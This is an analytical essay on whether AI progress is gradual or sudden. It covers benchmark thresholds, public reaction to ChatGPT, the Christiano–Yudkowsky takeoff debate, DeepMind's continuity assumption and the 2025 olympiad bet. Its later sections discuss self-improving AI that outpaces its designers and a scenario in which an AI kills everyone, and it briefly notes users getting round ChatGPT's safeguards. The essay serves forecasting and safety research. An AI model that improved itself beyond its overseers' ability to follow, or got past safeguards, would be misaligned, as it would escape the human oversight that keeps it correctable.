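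The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was about hacking, where the model stood out more than it did on general measures. Few of those alarmed could try it, so they were reacting to Anthropic's description of it and to the company's decision to hold it back, which was itself a sign of danger.

### Thresholds, access, memory and names

A steady gain in reliability can suddenly make a tool worth using. Suppose a job takes a person an hour, checking an AI's attempt takes 20 minutes, and a failed attempt means doing the whole job by hand. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, trying it first saves on average

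> minutes saved = 60*p* − 20

| Success rate | Average minutes saved |
|---|---|
| 20% | −8 |
| 30% | −2 |
| 40% | +4 |
| 60% | +16 |
| 80% | +28 |

The benefit rises evenly with the AI's success rate, but a sensible user would go from never using it at 30% to always using it at 40%. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, going from 30% to 40% takes about 2 ECI points, or less than two months of progress. The threshold is much higher for work that nobody checks. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the AI has to succeed more than 90% of the time to be worth using.

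Different jobs have different thresholds, so the jumps these cause should partly average out across the economy, as jumps on single tests do in a combined index. A widely publicised release can still lead people to notice many of these jumps at once, because many of them try the new model on their own work in the same week.

People whose tasks are easy can also miss large gains. Fu and colleagues quote OpenAI's remark that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "can be subtle" in casual conversation and appears only when a task is complex enough. For someone who mostly asks for help with emails, an older model may already do nearly everything they need, which leaves a newer model little room to improve, as on a saturated benchmark. This may have contributed to the disappointment with GPT-5.

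Sudden access has an effect similar to a long release lag. Before ChatGPT came out, developers had seen GPT-3 in 2020 and a series of better models since, but most people had seen none of them. MIT Technology Review (2023) describes ChatGPT as the most polished version so far in a line of models going back years. The public saw several years of progress at once, including progress that benchmarks had recorded long before.

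Expectations also affect which jumps people notice. Fortune (2023) reported that people who follow AI had widely anticipated GPT-4, whereas ChatGPT took almost everyone by surprise. OpenAI had played ChatGPT down. Liam Fedus, one of its developers, told Heaven that the team hadn't wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance. GPT-5 came with a promise of a leap, and its name invited comparison with the move from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If OpenAI had called o1 "GPT-5" in December 2024, the model with that name would have scored 13 points higher than GPT-4o.

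### Testing for a break in the public's response

Few researchers have tried to measure public reaction and technical progress together. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, built a statistical model that links monthly counts of AI-related US patent documents to an index of Google searches for 20 AI terms. They then looked for a break in each month of 2022:

1. Take the 12 months before and the 12 months after the candidate month.
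2. Fit the model once to the whole window, then separately to each half.
3. Score the month by how much better the separate fits predict the patent counts and the searches.

Four of the months had a prominent event: the image generators DALL-E 2 (April) and Stable Diffusion (August), the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October) and ChatGPT (November). The other eight served as placebos. A negative score means that splitting the window made the predictions worse. February, a placebo, had the highest score, at 0.36. November ranked 11th of 12, at −3.71. The months with events averaged −2.09 and the placebos −2.26.

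Rafe and Das report no robust break at any of the four events and describe their test as exploratory. They write that no event reached the top three, but DALL-E 2 is second in their table.

The ranking is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT was a jump in ability, because patents measure ability poorly. The US patent office normally publishes applications about 18 months after filing, so those that appeared in November 2022 mostly described work from the spring of 2021 or earlier. The patent half of the score also caused ChatGPT's low rank. On searches alone, splitting the window in November improved the predictions slightly, and November would have ranked fifth. Rafe and Das found that the estimated link between patents and searches shifted most around ChatGPT's launch, but did not count this in the score.

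The placebos are also imperfect. Each window is two years long, so all 12 include ChatGPT's launch, and neighbouring windows share nearly all their data. Each separate fit uses only 12 months of data, which may be why most of the scores are negative. The search data cover only the United States and measure attention, which can rise because people are impressed, worried or curious.

A more direct test would record each new model's benchmark scores, what a fixed group of people could do with it, and how good they thought it was. The group would have to include people who had not used the previous model, since they and regular users can react very differently to the same release.

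### What users notice and benchmarks miss

The small difference between ChatGPT and its predecessors on benchmarks was partly due to how researchers run the tests. Fu and colleagues put worked examples before each question because models without instruction training may do worse when given only the question, so a comparison without examples could underestimate them. This is a fair way to compare underlying ability, but it removes much of the advantage that instruction training gives ordinary users, who just type a request.

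Ye and colleagues showed how large this advantage can be. On many datasets, the original GPT-3 could rarely produce a usable answer unless the prompt ended with a cue such as "Answer". Researchers know to add the cue, but first-time chat users do not. Ye and colleagues also found that training on human preferences made answers more humanlike but did not improve most scores, and sometimes lowered them. A record based only on those tests would have shown little or no progress in the months when language models became usable by the public.

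Users' impressions are therefore a better guide than benchmark scores to how widely people will adopt a system and what they will try to do with it. They can also reveal problems that no test covers. Heaven reports that, after launch, OpenAI kept finding new ways people got round ChatGPT's safeguards, and Schulman said he had underestimated how much people would probe its politics.

Impressions are much less reliable for comparing abilities. In 2023 several groups trained small open models to chat in the style of ChatGPT. Fu and colleagues note that these models can seem similar to GPT-3.5 Turbo in small talk. Vicuna, one of these models, scores 93.9 on the ECI, while the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 113.0.

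*GPT-Fathom* (2023), a set of automatic tests of OpenAI's models, contrasts its approach with that of Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by which answers its users prefer. User ratings capture some of what people notice, such as tone and helpfulness, but they also favor answers that merely look good. OpenAI found the same weakness in ChatGPT's training, where trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough and so made the model too wordy.

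## Does the record since 2023 favour predictions of gradual or of sudden takeoff?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, debated on a blog whether AI takeoff would be gradual or sudden. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which people invented and improved many technologies over decades or centuries. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published a new case for gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky still expected a sudden one, and the two debated the question in 2021.

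### What Christiano and Yudkowsky predicted

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expects world economic output to double over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. AI Impacts also quotes a companion prediction that output will double over eight years before it doubles over two.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
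| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano takes 3% as the present growth rate. The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise, any year in which output doubled would also complete a four-year doubling, and the prediction could hardly fail.

Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, which can mislead because the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff of decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that is gradual but still very quick. Davidson expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

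Christiano's argument has three main steps:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse one will already be worth a great deal, in money and in military power.
3. Companies will see this coming and invest heavily, so they will build each intermediate version about as early as they can.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree most about the second step. Yudkowsky accepts that every system has precursors but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He points out that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but have not come close to reaching the Moon. He also expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. In his main scenario, output grows by about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone, so the fast growth that Christiano predicts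 never appears in the statistics.

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies will select for it. Yudkowsky thinks this misses the point, because evolution changed relatively few genes to turn an ape into a species that could build nuclear reactors. He concludes that some small design changes must greatly increase general ability, whatever the designer's aim.

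In his other main argument, he compares AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of these that split another atom. After 10,000 rounds, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 0.005% of the original number of neutrons, while a factor of 1.001 produces about 22,000 times as many. An engineer who raised the factor steadily would see nothing unusual in its value as it passed 1. By analogy, a benchmark score could rise smoothly through the point at which AI starts to improve itself faster than its designers can follow.

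The two men therefore predicted similar things about benchmarks before human-level AI. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful in each field and to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. For example, he expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve gradually, and eventually speed up programming a great deal. He allowed for faster gains in fields where people had spent little money. Yudkowsky expected OpenAI's coding model Codex to make "various jumps" over the years, but said his more confident predictions concerned a later stage.

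Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for bets that would separate their views and found very few. Christiano reports that they couldn't find any claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and that could be checked before the end of the world. If two people who disagree this strongly can't find a benchmark result to bet on, most benchmark results will do little to show which of them is right.

### DeepMind's version of continuity

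Google DeepMind's safety plans depend on a narrower claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. It makes no assumption about the pace of progress over time. If approximate continuity holds, the company can test its safety measures on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, instead of preparing for AI of any strength at any moment.

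Shah and colleagues can accept a sudden gain on three conditions:

- It is not too large, so no model goes from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one jump.
- Such gains are rare enough for developers to deal with each one at reasonable cost.
- It stays within a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses limit what anyone can do with it.

The first reasoning models met the first two conditions better than the third. Their gains came in stages, and no later step in the ECI record up to mid-2026 was as large, but they covered mathematics, science and programming together.

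Shah and colleagues support their assumption with four claims. The first is that very large jumps have historically been rare in fields that many people are trying to improve. They attribute this to large research efforts splitting into many smaller problems. If every problem has to be solved before the whole improves, the unsolved ones hold back the gain from any breakthrough. If the gains add up instead, their fluctuations average out. With 25 equally important problems that progress independently, the average fluctuates only a fifth as much as each one does.

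The historical evidence is the AI Impacts survey, which counts only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress and so would miss jumps worth months. The averaging argument also holds only if the problems are at least partly independent, and in 2024 a single training method improved results in several fields at once.

The next claim is that general capabilities don't jump when developers scale up their models in the usual way. Shah and colleagues cite David Owen's finding that researchers can predict aggregate benchmark scores to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in compute. That margin is wide enough to include GPT-4's 16-point gain over GPT-3.5 on MMLU, which many people regarded as a leap. A second study they cite predicted the average error rate across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the compute.

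Neither study covers the step at o1, which came with almost no increase in training compute. Shah and colleagues say a new training technique could bring a discontinuous improvement, though they consider it unlikely. This seems to describe o1, which came out four months before their paper, but they treat o1 as an example of the trend towards more general systems. They could attribute the gain to research effort, one of their inputs, but nobody has a good enough measure of research effort to test this.

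They claim that dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare and may often come from how researchers measure performance. They searched the literature on emergent abilities for models that went from chance to above 90% in one step of scaling. They found only a few, including GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a task that its designers had chosen to trip up language models. Both jumps came with a roughly tenfold increase in training compute. Most reported jumps were smaller than 50 percentage points.

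The claim has held up fairly well since then, although the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 came close to contradicting it. Shah and colleagues also identified two weaknesses in their case. Researchers may find the smooth measures that make a jump disappear only after the jump. Someone outside the company might also discover a better way to use a model that is already public, giving everyone new abilities that the developer never tested. OpenAI found that two harness settings tripled a model's ARC-AGI-3 score, which shows how large such a gain can be.

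Finally, they claim that the specific arguments for a future discontinuity are weak, though they find threshold effects the most convincing. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning helps only above a certain model size. But performance with written reasoning rises smoothly with size, and the threshold is just where it overtakes performance with the older way of prompting. The record so far can't confirm or refute claims about thresholds that no model has reached.

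Shah and colleagues take self-improving AI seriously as a cause of very rapid progress. They use a growth model in which *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *I* is research effort:

> growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here β measures how quickly further improvements get harder, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and θ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress then speeds up if *r* = λ ÷ β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

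If β is 1 and *r* is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before, so in the model an endless series of doublings takes less than eight times as long as the first. With an *r* of 0.83 instead, each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last. The best estimate of *r*, from computer chess, is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Estimates for four other fields have a median above 1 but are too uncertain to rule out a value below it. The model is also very simple, since it leaves out the computing power that experiments need and assumes that companies add no new chips.

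Even an *r* far above 1 would not refute approximate continuity, because Shah and colleagues count automated research as an input. If AI systems did a decade's research in a month, progress would be smooth relative to the research done but abrupt in calendar time. They accept that there is a significant chance of this. Their assumption and Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden break could therefore both be correct.

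### The olympiad bet

The 2021 debate led to one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem contest for secondary-school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal under the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano put about 20% on a silver or bronze medal and 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem.

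OpenAI announced a gold-level result at the International Math Olympiad on 19 July 2025. The announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, describes two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and proofs written in ordinary language. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reports a score of 35 out of 42, equal to five perfect solutions. The model was experimental, and OpenAI did not plan to release it for months. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that Google DeepMind announced a gold-level result the following Monday.

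The result surprised many forecasters as well as Christiano. A week earlier, traders in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold, had put the chance at 45%. After OpenAI's announcement, they raised it to 93%. Christiano later confirmed that the market should resolve to yes.

Christiano had worked out in advance that a gold medal would be one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because Yudkowsky had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. Somebody who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky's view 67%. Without a gold medal, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 92 ÷ 84, or about an eighth of a bit, and the same person would have given his view 52%. Even if every bet were worth a full bit, Yudkowsky would have to win seven in a row to move an undecided person to 99%.

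Christiano also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, which would multiply the odds by 2.3. Combined with the 8% chance he gave the medal, this implies he thought gold was about 13% likely if takeoff would be sudden and 6% likely otherwise.

There are good reasons to make a smaller update. Christiano called the bet a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was no trend to extrapolate. Companies had invested little in automated theorem proving, so a fast gain there is weak evidence about crowded fields. Luck also matters, since in some years four solved problems are enough for gold and some of the problems suit computers. One commenter argued that a win for Yudkowsky should multiply his odds by something like 1.05 instead of 2. Christiano largely agreed that doubling them would be an unreasonable rule for other people.

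Christiano discussed the bet as a question about automated theorem proving. However, OpenAI says its olympiad result came from a general reasoning model and not from olympiad-specific methods, so the result bears more directly on general AI than a win by a specialised theorem prover would have.

### How the record compares with both views

The olympiad result followed earlier progress on mathematics tests. In its announcement, OpenAI ranks four such tests by how long the best humans need per problem, and all four have published frontier scores.

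| Test | Time per problem for top humans | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.1 minutes | GPT-4, 92% | March 2023 |
| MATH | 1 minute | o1, 95% | September 2024 |
| AIME | 10 minutes | o3, 97% | December 2024 |
| IMO | 100 minutes | OpenAI's experimental model, 35 of 42 points | July 2025 |

Google DeepMind had also reached silver level on the 2024 olympiad, a year before the two golds. Intermediate systems existed at every stage, as Christiano's argument requires, and they followed each other quickly. The first tenfold increase in problem length took 18 months, and the next hundredfold increase took ten months. These rates are rough because the scores aren't equivalent, but that alone can't explain such a large speed-up.

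AI progress in mathematics had beaten forecasts before. A comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* links to a review of forecasts on the site Hypermind, where first-year progress on the MATH benchmark was far faster than predicted. The forecasters' mistakes were mostly about speed, though, and fast progress is not necessarily sudden.

On broader measures, even the steps of September 2024 and of Claude Mythos Preview amounted to only months of progress. There has been little evidence for the prediction that AI would advance by years of progress at once, well before it matched people.

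Yudkowsky's view of sudden takeoff did not require him to expect earlier jumps in public releases. He wrote in 2021 that one can always look back and find some earlier system that foreshadowed the final one, and that the physical world is continuous but does not always look smooth to people. He pictured the dangerous AI as a research prototype far ahead of any commercial product, so public releases could improve smoothly until very shortly before takeoff.

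But if nothing before the threshold matters, then neither does some of the evidence Yudkowsky used in the same exchange. He cited AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go program), GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 as evidence against people who expected smooth progress. If surprising jumps in weak systems do count in favour of a sudden takeoff, then years without a very large jump have to count at least slightly against it.

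Christiano has a similar defence against the faster progress since 2024, because he never predicted a constant pace. He told Yudkowsky that at some point AI would make the whole field of AI research twice as fast, and that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. A gradual takeoff of this kind would produce a steeper slope. But the speed-up of 2024 only weakly supports his view, because it came before AI was doing much of the research, and new training methods explain it better.

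The economic half of Christiano's prediction is in more doubt. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double it in four years, while AI has gone from school arithmetic to olympiad problems in little over two years. If output were to double in a single year starting in 2031, his prediction would require a complete four-year doubling to begin by 2027. Fast progress in the laboratory with little effect on the economy is closer to what Yudkowsky described. Christiano said in 2021 that he would put little stock in his prediction if the most drastic changes came as early as 2025.

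### How far the record should move a belief

Bayes' rule quantifies these comparisons. It multiplies the prior odds of a belief by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the alternative is true. The probabilities below are illustrative, except for the two olympiad forecasts, which stand in for the gradual and sudden views. Two versions of the sudden view are listed separately because they imply different things about the record so far.

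| Evidence since 2023 | If takeoff will be gradual | If one late break is coming | If large breaks happen at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker systems came first, and no release was more than about a year ahead of trend | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Progress sped up in 2024, with a step worth months | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 16% |

The three ratios comparing a gradual takeoff with a late break are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.6, so even odds become 0.6 to 1, and the probability of a gradual takeoff falls from 50% to 38%. The commenter suggested that the olympiad result multiplies the odds by only 1.05 in favour of a sudden takeoff. In that case, the product is about 1.14 and the probability of a gradual takeoff rises from 50% to 53%.

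| Alternative to gradual takeoff | Weight given to the olympiad bet | Belief in gradual takeoff, starting from 50% | Starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One late break | Factor of 2 | 38% | 58% |
| One late break | Factor of 1.05 | 53% | 73% |
| Breaks at every stage | Factor of 2 | 64% | 81% |
| Breaks at every stage | Factor of 1.05 | 77% | 89% |

The starting probability of 70% for gradual takeoff matches Christiano's 30% for a sudden one. The record favours gradual takeoff in all four cases when the alternative is a sudden takeoff with breaks at every stage. If the alternative is a single late break, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky believes, the direction of the update depends on how much weight one bet gets. The calculation also counts some evidence twice, because reasoning training led to both the faster progress and the olympiad medals. Correcting for this would move the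 results in the first and third rows somewhat towards gradual takeoff.

A late break from the trend would show more clearly in the speed of AI research than in test scores. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in 2026 and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, though it is very unsure of AI's share. This is close to the first milestone that Christiano described, but he meant the whole field. If he is right, research should now speed up visibly at many companies over a period of years, and the economy should begin to follow. Yudkowsky thinks AI could go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month.
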